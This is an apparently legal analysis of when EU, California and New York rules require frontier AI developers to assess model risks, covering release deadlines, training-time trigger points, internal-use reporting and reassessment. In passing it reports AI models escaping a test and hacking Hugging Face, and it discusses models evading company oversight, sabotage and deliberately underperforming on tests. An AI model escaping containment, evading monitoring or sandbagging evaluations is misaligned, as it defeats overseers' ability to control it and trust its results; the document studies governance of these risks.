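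On the narrower reading, the law requires a developer to summarise only the assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework, meaning those the framework called for. If the framework called for none before release, the developer has nothing to summarise.

California's legislative history favours the narrower reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The word "whether" would make little sense if the bill made assessment compulsory. Elsewhere the committee writes that the report must include the results of "any risk assessments".

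The committee also contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before deployment, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener and his colleagues could have reused this wording in SB 53 but did not.

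The bill's purpose supports the same conclusion. The committee cites an expert report that compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. The companies had already done the research, so the remedy was to disclose it.

Under SB 53's penalty clause, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a compliant document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The clause includes no penalty for releasing a model without assessing it or for releasing a dangerous one.

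A committee analysis does not bind a court, and it is weaker evidence of what New York's lawmakers intended, although they copied the text. Still, the narrower reading has the better support. In practice, the answer depends on what the developer's framework promises. Consider three possible clauses:

- **"We assess every new frontier model before deployment."** The developer must finish the assessment before release, because it has to comply with its own framework. Both readings give the same result.
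- **"We run automated tests on every new model, and a full assessment if it is notably more capable than the last one."** The developer could release a model after the automated tests alone and summarise those. This resembles Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and it is probably lawful under both readings, since the statutes do not define how thorough an assessment must be.
- **"We assess every new model within 30 days after deployment."** On the narrower reading, the developer could publish a report on release day stating that it had not yet done any assessment.

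The readings lead to different results on the last clause, but a developer would be unwise to assess only after release even if the narrower reading is right. The state could argue that the framework itself fails to comply, because such a developer has no real way of "reviewing assessments" when it decides to deploy. That argument is stronger in New York, which requires a more detailed framework. Releasing a model without any prior assessment is therefore hard to defend in either state, though a thin or old assessment is much easier to defend.

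### The ban that New York repealed

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a bill from June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an ...". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human intervention.

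Before deployment, the developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and publish a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested for unreasonable risk, including the risk that someone might modify the model or run it with more computing power. The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them, though only "as and when reasonably possible".

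None of these clauses explicitly required the developer to complete an assessment before release. The ban made one necessary in practice, because a company that had not tested its model could not know whether releasing it was legal. But a company that released an untested model that turned out to be safe would not have broken the ban.

Under the ban in the June 2025 text, a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own protocol perfectly. A signatory of the EU Code, by contrast, compares its model with criteria that it wrote itself. The June 2025 text also used a broader definition of "deploy" than the current one, which included the developer's own use of a model for purposes other than developing or evaluating models or complying with the law.

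Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some merit. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, so a developer deciding whether to release a model with a small chance of helping a terrorist would have had no threshold to apply. Lawmakers could have specified tests or criteria, but they removed the ban instead.

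The replacement gave up New York's control over which models developers may release, but it added a transparency report. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original law had no counterpart to this report. Under the June 2025 text, a developer had to publish its protocol but could keep the test results in its files. From January 2027, it must publish a summary of the results by the day it releases the model.

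New York may tighten this later. The amended law lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", as Cooley quotes it. The office could plausibly require developers to state when they ran each test. It would have a weaker basis for ordering them to run tests before release, because its power is described in terms of reporting.

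### A release on Monday 1 March 2027

Suppose a company is both a signatory of the Code and a large frontier developer under the state laws. It plans to release a new flagship model in the EU, California and New York on the same day, 1 March 2027. Ignoring public holidays, its calendar looks like this:

| Date in 2027 | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 29 January | Public call for outside evaluators, if the company has none | Nothing due |
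| 1 to 26 February | Evaluations, 20 business days | Whatever assessments the company's framework requires |
| 15 February | Latest date to confirm the framework | No separate deadline before release |
| 1 March | Full assessment finished and risks judged acceptable before release; Model Report or interim report due | Transparency report published by the time of release |
| 22 March | Full Model Report due, if delayed | No delay available |

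The date of 15 February comes from Measure 1.1, which requires a signatory to confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. To confirm it, the signatory must obtain the approvals its own procedures require. It then has five business days, in this case until 22 February, to give the AI Office access to the framework. A company that already has a confirmed framework from an earlier model doesn't need to repeat these steps.

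A company writing its first framework could wait until this deadline, 15 February, to settle what level of risk is acceptable. Its testers will have been at work for two weeks by then, so it could see the early results first. A second deadline in Measure 1.1 may prevent this, because the company must also confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. If it sent that notice by 4 January, it must settle its criteria by 1 February, when testing begins. Developers of very large models usually know well in advance that they will cross the compute threshold, and knowing this triggers the duty to notify, so the four-week deadline will often come first.

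Testing finishes on Friday 26 February, which leaves the company only one weekend to complete its risk estimates, decide whether the risks are acceptable and write at least the interim report. It could do much of this work while the tests are running, but would have to revise it if a late result changed the findings.

Suppose that on 24 February the testers find that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company judges this risk unacceptable under its own criteria. It cannot release the model in the EU on 1 March unless it first reduces the risk and completes another round of assessment, so the EU release will probably be delayed. The company can reuse its results on other risks where they are still valid, but it has to test the new safeguards, including against attempts to get around them.

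Neither American statute would itself forbid the company to release the model in California and New York on 1 March. The company's own framework would be an obstacle only if it contains a promise not to deploy such a model. If it does not, the company could release the model that day, but would have to publish a summary of its testers' findings on the same day. It could redact details that would endanger public safety, but would have to explain why.

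## When must a model be tested while it is still being developed?

A signatory of the EU Code can leave its full assessment until shortly before release, when it may already have been training the model for months. During those months, it must assess the model's risks "continuously" and "along the entire model lifecycle", but it can choose when to run tests as long as it can justify the choice. California and New York set no test date during training.

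### Lighter-touch evaluations and trigger points

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code lists three sources of information for this continuous assessment: lighter-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", monitoring of the model once it is on the market, and information about serious incidents. During development, a signatory depends mostly on the lighter-touch evaluations, because the model is not yet on the market and there may be no incidents to learn from.

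These tests need not meet the Code's standards for a full assessment, so the developer does not have to give its testers four weeks, bring in outside evaluators or use the best available techniques for drawing out what the model can do. An automated set of virology questions that an engineer runs overnight on a checkpoint would qualify. Such a test is easy to repeat often, but a low score is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

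The Code suggests six ways to define a trigger point:

- **time**, for instance every month
- **training compute**, for instance every fourfold increase
- **development stage**, for instance the end of pre-training
- **user access**, for instance when staff outside the research team can first use the model
- **inference compute**, the computation that a model uses while it is answering
- **affordances**, the tools and permissions that a model has, such as access to the internet

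These are only examples, and a signatory may use one of them, several, or something else. The Code sets no specific thresholds for training compute, inference compute or affordances, so *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) overstates the rule when it says that Measure 1.2 mandates evaluations when such thresholds are crossed. A signatory that tests every month may not need a compute trigger at all.

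Under Measure 1.1, the signatory's framework must include "a description and justification of the trigger points and their usage". A framework in which the developer promised to test "regularly", as Google DeepMind did in February 2025, would not meet this requirement, because it describes no trigger point.

### How much the word "appropriate" limits the choice

A trigger point, like the time allowed for testing, must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary. Under the glossary, a developer may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or an even more innovative approach. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at a given time. A developer therefore can't justify its trigger points solely by its own schedule. If its competitors all test during training and it does not, it has to explain why its approach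 is at least as good.

This standard depends on industry practice, so if every leading developer tested rarely, rare testing might pass for best practice. The Code's recitals partly guard against this. They state that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk, and that every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

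The definition also limits over-testing, because a test must be necessary as well as suitable. The recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk at each point in a model's lifecycle. A company training a small model that is clearly weaker than its current flagship could reasonably plan fewer tests than for the flagship's successor.

Signatories must keep records of their evaluations and key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The office can therefore compare the tests a developer ran with the trigger points in the developer's framework, but the Code does not require developers to submit each result during training.

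### When a result forces a closer look

Depending on the results, a signatory must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one. The Code doesn't specify which scores require which response. A developer with a worrying result could start by running a few more automated tests and fairly argue that it had broadened the assessment.

Measure 4.2 sets a firmer limit, because it bars a developer from continuing development, as well as from releasing the model, while risks are unacceptable or foreseeably about to become so. Suppose a checkpoint in March scores just below the level at which the developer would consider the biological risk unacceptable, and the trend suggests that the model will pass that level in April. The developer would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before training the model further.

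It is less clear how a signatory is supposed to determine that the risks are acceptable early in training, when there is hardly a model to test. The most workable approach is to start with a forecast and update it at each trigger point. The Code already requires a forecast of this kind, since a developer must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A developer that expects to cross a tier late in a training run would struggle to justify a schedule with no test shortly before that point.

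### When the lifecycle begins and when the Commission must know

Under Recital 114 of the AI Act, developers should take measures along a model's entire lifecycle, but the Act does not define when the lifecycle starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) date it from "the start of the large pre-training run". Smaller experimental runs before that do not count. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same lifecycle, so trigger points for testing that stop at the end of pre-training would leave part of development uncovered.

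The guidelines matter most to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. The guidelines interpret Article 55 as requiring continuous assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, which "may involve" ongoing measures together with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". This interpretation does not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a non-signatory that runs no tests during training should expect questions from the Commission.

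Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period starts with that estimate. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring compute in case the model crosses the threshold.

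The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it. It need not include a testing plan. A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the developer's duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

A company that is new to the Code has up to two weeks to notify the Commission and another four to confirm its framework. If it makes its estimate the day before training starts, it could train the model for about six weeks before it has to settle its trigger points. An established signatory already has a framework that applies from the first day.

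### Do the duties reach a model that is never released?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads this as excluding pre-training and post-training done before any deployment. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

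Read literally, this would leave developers with no legal duty to test during training, even for models they later release. It conflicts with Article 55, as the Act's definition of a general-purpose model does, and with Article 52, which can require notification before training is complete. One way to reconcile the provisions is to say that release brings a model under the Act, and that its developer must then be able to show it had been assessing the risks since pre-training. A developer that intends to release its model would be unwise to plan on a narrower reading.

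The question is harder when a company trains a model only for its own use, such as writing code or running experiments. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides and calls it open.

The argument that the Act does not cover such a model rests on Article 2(1). For AI systems, the products developers build around models, the article covers both placing on the market and "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. The exclusion in the Act's definition of these models supports the same reading.

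The case for including internal use relies mainly on recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs to be connected to tools, code and data, which makes it part of a system. Pistillo finds this argument persuasive, as do Kwon and Casper.

Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the exception applies only to models without systemic risk, so the most capable models could not use it. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under Pistillo's narrow interpretation,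 this would cover a model built to study how deception arises, but probably not one that speeds up the company's product development.

The broader reading relies on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Still, it is the stronger reading for a powerful model that staff in the EU use in their daily work. Otherwise, as Pistillo points out, the Act could cover a modest in-house system but not the developer's most capable model. A model that never leaves the training cluster, or that only staff outside the EU use, would be much harder to bring within the Act.

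Whether connecting a model to an internal system counts as placing it on the market also affects when the full assessment is due. If it does count, a signatory must finish the assessment before its staff start relying on the system, which may be months before any public release. If it does not, a company that never releases the model may never face the deadline.

### Three schedules for a five-month run

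Suppose a signatory's training run grows from 10^25 to 10^27 operations over five months, or about 152 days. If the company uses the same number of chips throughout, the total rises by roughly 2×10^26 operations a month. Three possible triggers would work out as follows:

| Trigger | Tests before the end of the run | Days on which they fall | Longest time without a test | Largest growth in compute between tests |
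|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold increase in compute | Three, at 4×10^25, 1.6×10^26 and 6.4×10^26 | 5, 23 and 97 | 74 days | Fourfold |
| Every month | Four | About 30, 61, 91 and 122 | About a month | About 21-fold, in the first month |
| End of training only | None | None | 152 days | 100-fold |

The fourfold trigger has a precedent in Anthropic's 2025 policy, although Anthropic counted effective compute and used the trigger for comprehensive assessments. The trigger prevents a model's compute from growing more than fourfold without a test. If the developer builds in a matching safety margin, as Google DeepMind did with its early warning evaluations, extra compute alone should not bring the model to a dangerous level unnoticed.

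However, two of the three tests come in the first 23 days, when the model may still be weaker than models the company has already assessed. None comes in the last 55 days. The next trigger would be at 2.56×10^27 operations, which fine-tuning might never reach even if it made the model much more capable. A developer could probably justify this schedule if it added a trigger for fine-tuning or for access to new tools.

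Under the monthly trigger, compute grows about 21-fold before the first test, so a developer would need good grounds for thinking that the model could not become dangerous in that month. Compute then grows less between tests, doubling in the second month and rising by about a third in the fourth. The schedule also continues through fine-tuning. This trigger is probably the easiest of the three to justify for a company that already has a strong model and expects new dangers to appear late in training.

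Testing only at the end of training is the hardest option to defend. The Code allows triggers based on development stages, and the end of training is one, but a developer that uses no other trigger gets no test results on the model during the five months in which it must assess the model continuously. It has only forecasts to show that it may keep training. Forecasts are unlikely to be enough for a run that ends at 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though they might be enough for a model certain to remain weaker than one the developer has already assessed.

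For a developer new to the Code, the first tests may also come before the framework is due. The developer has six weeks to confirm its framework, so it could pass the fourfold triggers on days 5 and 23 before it has committed to using them.

### Should the law fix a test date during training?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to test a model while it is still being developed. Both laws require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews assessments, including when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines extensive use. Both laws also require developers to report on internal use, whether or not they tested the model during training. METR's overview of the state laws lists no test date before the end of training either.

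The strongest reason for fixing a date for testing is that a model can do harm before its developer has finished it. Someone could steal it, or it could misbehave while staff are using it. According to the system card that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training. Testing only the finished model is too late to address the risks from those snapshots.

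A fixed date is also easier to check than a trigger based on changes to a model because, as Kwon and Casper point out, such a trigger depends on the developer's own view of which changes matter. A company could give a model ten small new permissions over a month and treat each as too minor to require a test, even if together they greatly increased what the model could do.

The best argument against a fixed date is that the test might underestimate the model's capabilities. A model partway through pre-training usually hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may fail a test that it would pass after a few days of fine-tuning. A developer can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint before testing it, but this takes time and staff, and a company that only wanted to meet the deadline could skip this step and report a reassuringly low score.

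Choosing the number is also difficult. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities. As for calendar intervals, Kwon and Casper warn that even quarterly reports can become "periodic snapshots of moving targets" when a company changes its internal models every day. Legislators would also have to update the number as training methods change, though this need not require a new law. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold for systemic risk through a delegated act.

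These objections are convincing against a single schedule for every developer, but much less convincing against a legal maximum time between tests. A rule that no large training run may continue for more than, say, two months without a test would rule out testing only at the end of training. Developers could still test more often, or at the points where they expect new dangers. The rule would have to specify how thoroughly developers must prepare a checkpoint for testing, because otherwise they could comply by running the least demanding test.

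## How often must developers report risks from their own internal use of models?

California and New York both require large frontier developers to send a state office summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California, the developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the state has to agree. Neither law expressly requires a new assessment each quarter.

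Most of the other state risk-reporting deadlines depend on release. If a developer's staff start using a new model in January and the company releases it in November, ten months pass before a transparency report is due. If the company never releases the model, no report is ever due, and it is unsettled whether EU law covers such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified California's summaries by writing that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", while transparency reports cover only released models.

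OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it.

It is unclear whether the quarterly summaries would cover the risk of such an escape. Neither state defines "internal use", and both list "development" and "use" separately in their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a model being tested is still in development rather than in use, so assessments of what it might do during a test need not go to the state. That argument fits the wording but conflicts with the committee's aim of learning about risks before release.

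### The two clauses compared

California's reporting clause is section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code. New York's is section 1422(2) of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which gave the RAISE Act its final form. New York's lawmakers copied most of California's sentence but changed the part about who sets the schedule.

| Point | California | New York |
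|---|---|---|
| What the developer sends | Summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Default | Every three months | Every three months |
| Alternative | Another "reasonable schedule specified by" the developer | Another "reasonable schedule requested by" the developer and "agreed upon by the office" |
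| Form | In writing, with written updates "as appropriate" | The same |

Summaries of the New York law often omit this difference. Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) mention only the three-month interval. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions the alternative and advises large developers to consider whether to seek an agreement to report less often.

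### A developer that prefers one summary a year

Suppose a large frontier developer wants to send one summary a year, on 31 December, starting in 2027. In California, it can announce this schedule to Cal OES in writing. It does not have to wait for a reply, and the statute gives Cal OES no power to reject the schedule. To challenge the schedule as too infrequent, the Attorney General would have to sue and persuade a court that it is not "reasonable".

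The outcome of that case would be hard to predict. The developer could argue that a year cannot be unreasonable in itself, because the legislature chose a yearly interval for reviewing frameworks. The state could answer that the legislature chose three months for this particular duty, and that a company may train, use and replace a model within a year. The state's argument seems stronger against a company that puts new models into internal use every few months than against one that uses the same model all year.

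In New York, the developer must keep to the three-month schedule until the office agrees to another. The law does not fix the first date, but three months from 1 January 2027 is 1 April, so a developer still waiting for an answer then should send any summary that is due. The office can also bargain. For example, it could accept two summaries a year if the developer sends an extra one whenever it starts using a new model.

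The schedule can determine whether a state learns about a model before the public does. Suppose a developer assesses a model's risks, lets staff start using it on 15 January 2027, and releases it on 1 November. On the default schedule, the state would receive the first summary around 1 April, seven months before the release. On the yearly schedule, it would receive the summary on 31 December, two months after the developer had to publish its transparency report.

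A developer can also change its California schedule later, because the clause allows "written updates" and sets no notice period. For example, it could write to Cal OES in late March that it was moving from quarterly to half-yearly summaries, and so postpone the summary due in April. The Attorney General could argue that a schedule changed to avoid a deadline is not reasonable. In New York, such a change would presumably need the office's agreement again.

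From January 2027, most large developers will probably have to prepare quarterly summaries for New York, and sending the same summaries to California would take little extra work. But an unreleased model that only staff in San Francisco use may have too little connection with New York for that state's law to apply. The developer would then have to follow only the schedule it chose for California. If staff in a New York office also use the model, the model probably counts as operating in New York.

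### Does each quarter require a new assessment?

The wording of both clauses favours reading them as a duty to report, not to assess. The developer must "transmit" a summary, and "every three months" describes how often it does so. The word "any" allows for a quarter in which there was no assessment to summarise. The California Legislature could have explicitly required a quarterly assessment, since elsewhere in the same section it requires a developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year.

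The legislative analyses support the same reading. The Assembly committee explains that late amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and instead required confidential summaries to Cal OES. The California State Assembly's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzes the 2 September version, which predates the 5 September amendments, and does not list these summaries among the bill's main provisions. The amendments changed who would see the assessments, and the committee does not describe them as adding a duty to conduct assessments. A later Senate floor analysis also restates the duty as a summary of "any assessment".

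Legal commentators paraphrase the Californian clause in two ways. DLA Piper (2025) keeps the words "any assessment". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, writes that a company must periodically send "an assessment of any catastrophic risks" from internal use, and the law firm O'Melveny writes that developers must report "their assessment" on a recurring basis. Carnegie's version moves "any" from the assessment to the risks, which changes a duty to report whatever assessments exist into a duty to have one. None of the three argues for its reading, so the paraphrases are weak evidence of what the clause means.

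There is a better argument for a duty to assess, because the summaries would not give the state the early view of risks that the committee wanted if a developer could comply by sending nothing. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, an instruction that New York's law lacks. A California court could use this to reject a developer's claim that it never had to assess internal use. Reading a duty to assess every quarter into a sentence about sending summaries would be a much bigger step.

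The framework closes part of the gap because in both states it must cover "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer still chooses how often to assess. A developer that commits to quarterly assessments in its framework must carry out each one, while a developer that commits to an assessment before each major internal rollout may not have to do any in a year without a rollout.

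Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly finds that SB 53 as a whole does not require continuous validation, and concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". That conclusion is slightly too harsh, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it fairly describes a framework that gives no dates.

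Once a developer has made an assessment, it has little choice about reporting it. The phrase "any assessment" most naturally includes every assessment, so a company that made three in a quarter could not leave one out because it disliked the results. It also could not easily withhold an assessment because it found the risk too small to meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws, in describing the reporting channel, refer to assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk, which covers reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

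Quarterly reporting creates an awkward incentive to assess internal use less often, because fewer assessments leave less to report. A developer that assesses its internal use every month has twelve assessments a year to summarise, while one that does so once a year may have nothing new to send in three quarters out of four. The laws do not specify what a developer should do in a quarter without an assessment. The safest course is to send a short statement that there was none, which would at least let the office compare the gap with the developer's framework.

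### Review before "extensive" internal use

The closest thing to a checkpoint before internal use in either law is the requirement that frameworks cover how developers review assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The review has to be part of the decision, so a framework that scheduled it for six months after a company-wide rollout would not meet the requirement.

Carnegie describes a stricter duty than the statutes impose. It says the framework must explain, before extensive use begins, what assessments and mitigations the company has in place and why it considers them adequate. The statutes require the developer to describe how it reviews adequacy. The developer can write that description once for all its models and does not have to publish a new justification each time its staff start using another model.

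Neither law defines "extensive" use. A company could measure it by how many employees use the model, how much computing power the model consumes, or which systems it can reach, and these measures can give different answers. For example, if twenty researchers run thousands of automated agents day and night, with permission to change the company's code, that use is extensive by computing power and access. But a company that counts employees could conclude that no review is due.

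Internal use can also grow without a formal decision. For example, one team tries a model, a second asks for access, and within two months most engineers rely on it. A framework can address this by naming an event that triggers a review, such as the first use of the model outside the team that trained it. Neither California nor New York requires a framework to name such an event, though New York's requirement for detail makes it harder for a developer to repeat the word "extensively" without explaining it.

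New York's office could define extensive use by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Cal OES has no comparable general rulemaking power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Unless the legislature amends the law or a court interprets the term, developers in California will work with their own definitions.

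Requiring a quarterly summary does not by itself ensure that developers assess a model before their staff use it widely. A developer could roll out a model to all its staff in January, assess it in March and report on time in April. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

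### Who can see the summaries

California exempts the summaries from its Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use the Act to obtain them. Cal OES must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public therefore cannot check what a developer reported, or whether it reported every three months. Neither law requires the developer or the state to publish the reporting schedule.

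The legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these documents could contain information that would threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model evaded a company's monitoring, but a much weaker reason to withhold the date Cal OES received the summary. The date might hint that an unreleased model exists if a developer reported only when it had a new one, but it would reveal almost nothing on a fixed quarterly schedule.

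Official reports may not fill the gap. Cal OES must publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, but the law does not require it to count or describe the internal-use summaries. New York's office could state how many developers reported on time, because its annual report, due from 2028, must include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

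The two states also differ on sharing the summaries within government. New York's office may pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law. A similar clause in California's law covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not the internal-use summaries. It is therefore unclear how readily Cal OES could pass a summary to the Attorney General, the only one who can sue a developer over a late or incomplete summary.

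New York's exemption from public records requests appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. Read literally, the exemption does not cover the summaries it was meant to protect. A court would probably correct the reference, because the law elsewhere requires a confidential channel for the summaries and restricted access to them. Until the legislature fixes the mistake, someone who requests the summaries can at least argue that they are not exempt.

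### What California and the developers have disclosed

Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and "periodic summaries" of internal-use assessments. The page reproduces the statutory clause on schedules but offers no template for a summary and no test for whether a schedule is reasonable. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how long a summary should be or whether it should give the dates of the assessments it covers.

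OpenAI tells the public little about when it assesses risks from internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". OpenAI promises evaluations before deployment, but the framework's section on analysing risks sets no interval for assessing models that only OpenAI's staff use.

OpenAI's framework also limits which internal uses it covers. Its assessment process covers models released outside the company and, "in some cases", the risk that an internal model circumvents oversight. California's clause names that risk as one example of what a framework must address. Another example would be an employee using an internal model with few safeguards to help make a biological weapon. On its face, OpenAI's wording excludes that risk for unreleased models. If the company doesn't assess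 the risk, the summaries won't cover it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company will use separate documents where the law requires something different. For California, that document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic describes as covering sabotage by AI and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Sabotage and loss of control are particularly relevant to internal use because a company's own model may have access to the code and systems that staff use to monitor it. Anthropic's announcement of the framework describes which risks the company assesses and how it ranks them, but does not indicate when Cal OES should expect a summary.

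Anthropic has also proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, describing their overall position on the most severe risks. These reports would be less frequent than the summaries developers send every three months under the states' default schedule, and they might not cover internal use in detail. But outside evaluators could review them, and the public could tell if one was late.

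## When must a released model be assessed again?

A signatory of the EU Code must assess a released model again when it has good reason to doubt its earlier conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It must also reassess its most capable models at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies. California and New York set no interval for released models. They require a new transparency report only when a developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

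### Five grounds for a new assessment

A signatory's Model Report has to justify why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code requires the signatory to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". Under Measure 1.2, the same grounds call for a new full assessment, so rewriting the report is not enough. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

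1. One of the conditions under which the developer expected its justification to fail has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
3. The use of the model, or the systems that contain it, have changed materially or will do so.
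4. A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because researchers have found much better ways to test models.

The developer defines the first ground itself, because its Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) promises to document such conditions, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts. If a condition is precise, such as an outsider getting past the safeguards against biological misuse, the AI Office can check whether it has been met. A developer gains little by keeping its list short, because the other four grounds apply whether or not it foresaw them.

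Customers can trigger the third ground without asking the developer. If a utility builds a chatbot's underlying model into software that controls a power grid, the developer may have to reconsider a justification that assumed people would mostly use the model for writing and coding.

The fourth ground can involve another company's model. A "similar model" is one that the signatory can assume, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face. If that is right, the incident also gave other signatories with similar models a reason to check whether their justifications still held.

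Under the fifth ground, a developer may have to reassess a model that has not changed, for example if researchers discover that it recognised the tests and deliberately did badly on them.

It is less clear whether one of these events is enough by itself. The second, third and fifth grounds contain the word "materially", but the first and fourth do not. On a literal reading, a single near miss (a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not) would call for a full assessment. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may see near misses every week, and those that its safeguards stopped as expected may even support its justification. The more sensible reading is that a near miss reopens the assessment if the Model Report treated such an event as impossible or very unlikely.

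### Before the change, or within a reasonable time

The deadline depends on what prompted the update. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the full assessment and update the Model Report before offering the changed version on the market. For other grounds, such as an incident, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. The distinction makes sense because a developer can postpone an upgrade, unlike an incident.

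The strict deadline applies only when a change gives the developer reasonable grounds to think its justification has been materially undermined. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has a reason to call an upgrade minor. The Code's guidance of at least 20 business days for most evaluations also applies to reassessments, so treating an upgrade as material can delay it by about a month.

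If the AI Office asks why a developer skipped the full assessment, the obvious evidence would be a lighter-touch evaluation of the upgraded model, since these tests continue after release. If the results barely changed, the developer has a decent case. If it ran no tests, it would have to rely on its expectations alone, which would be hard to defend for an upgrade it was advertising as a big improvement.

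The Code does not define a reasonable amount of time. If a published attack defeats the main safeguard on a flagship model, a few weeks seems more defensible than six months, or perhaps two months if the developer has to design new tests. A developer might cite the six months it gets when a reference model (the older model it used for comparison under the "similarly safe" rule) turns out to be unsafe, but that period mainly covers models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

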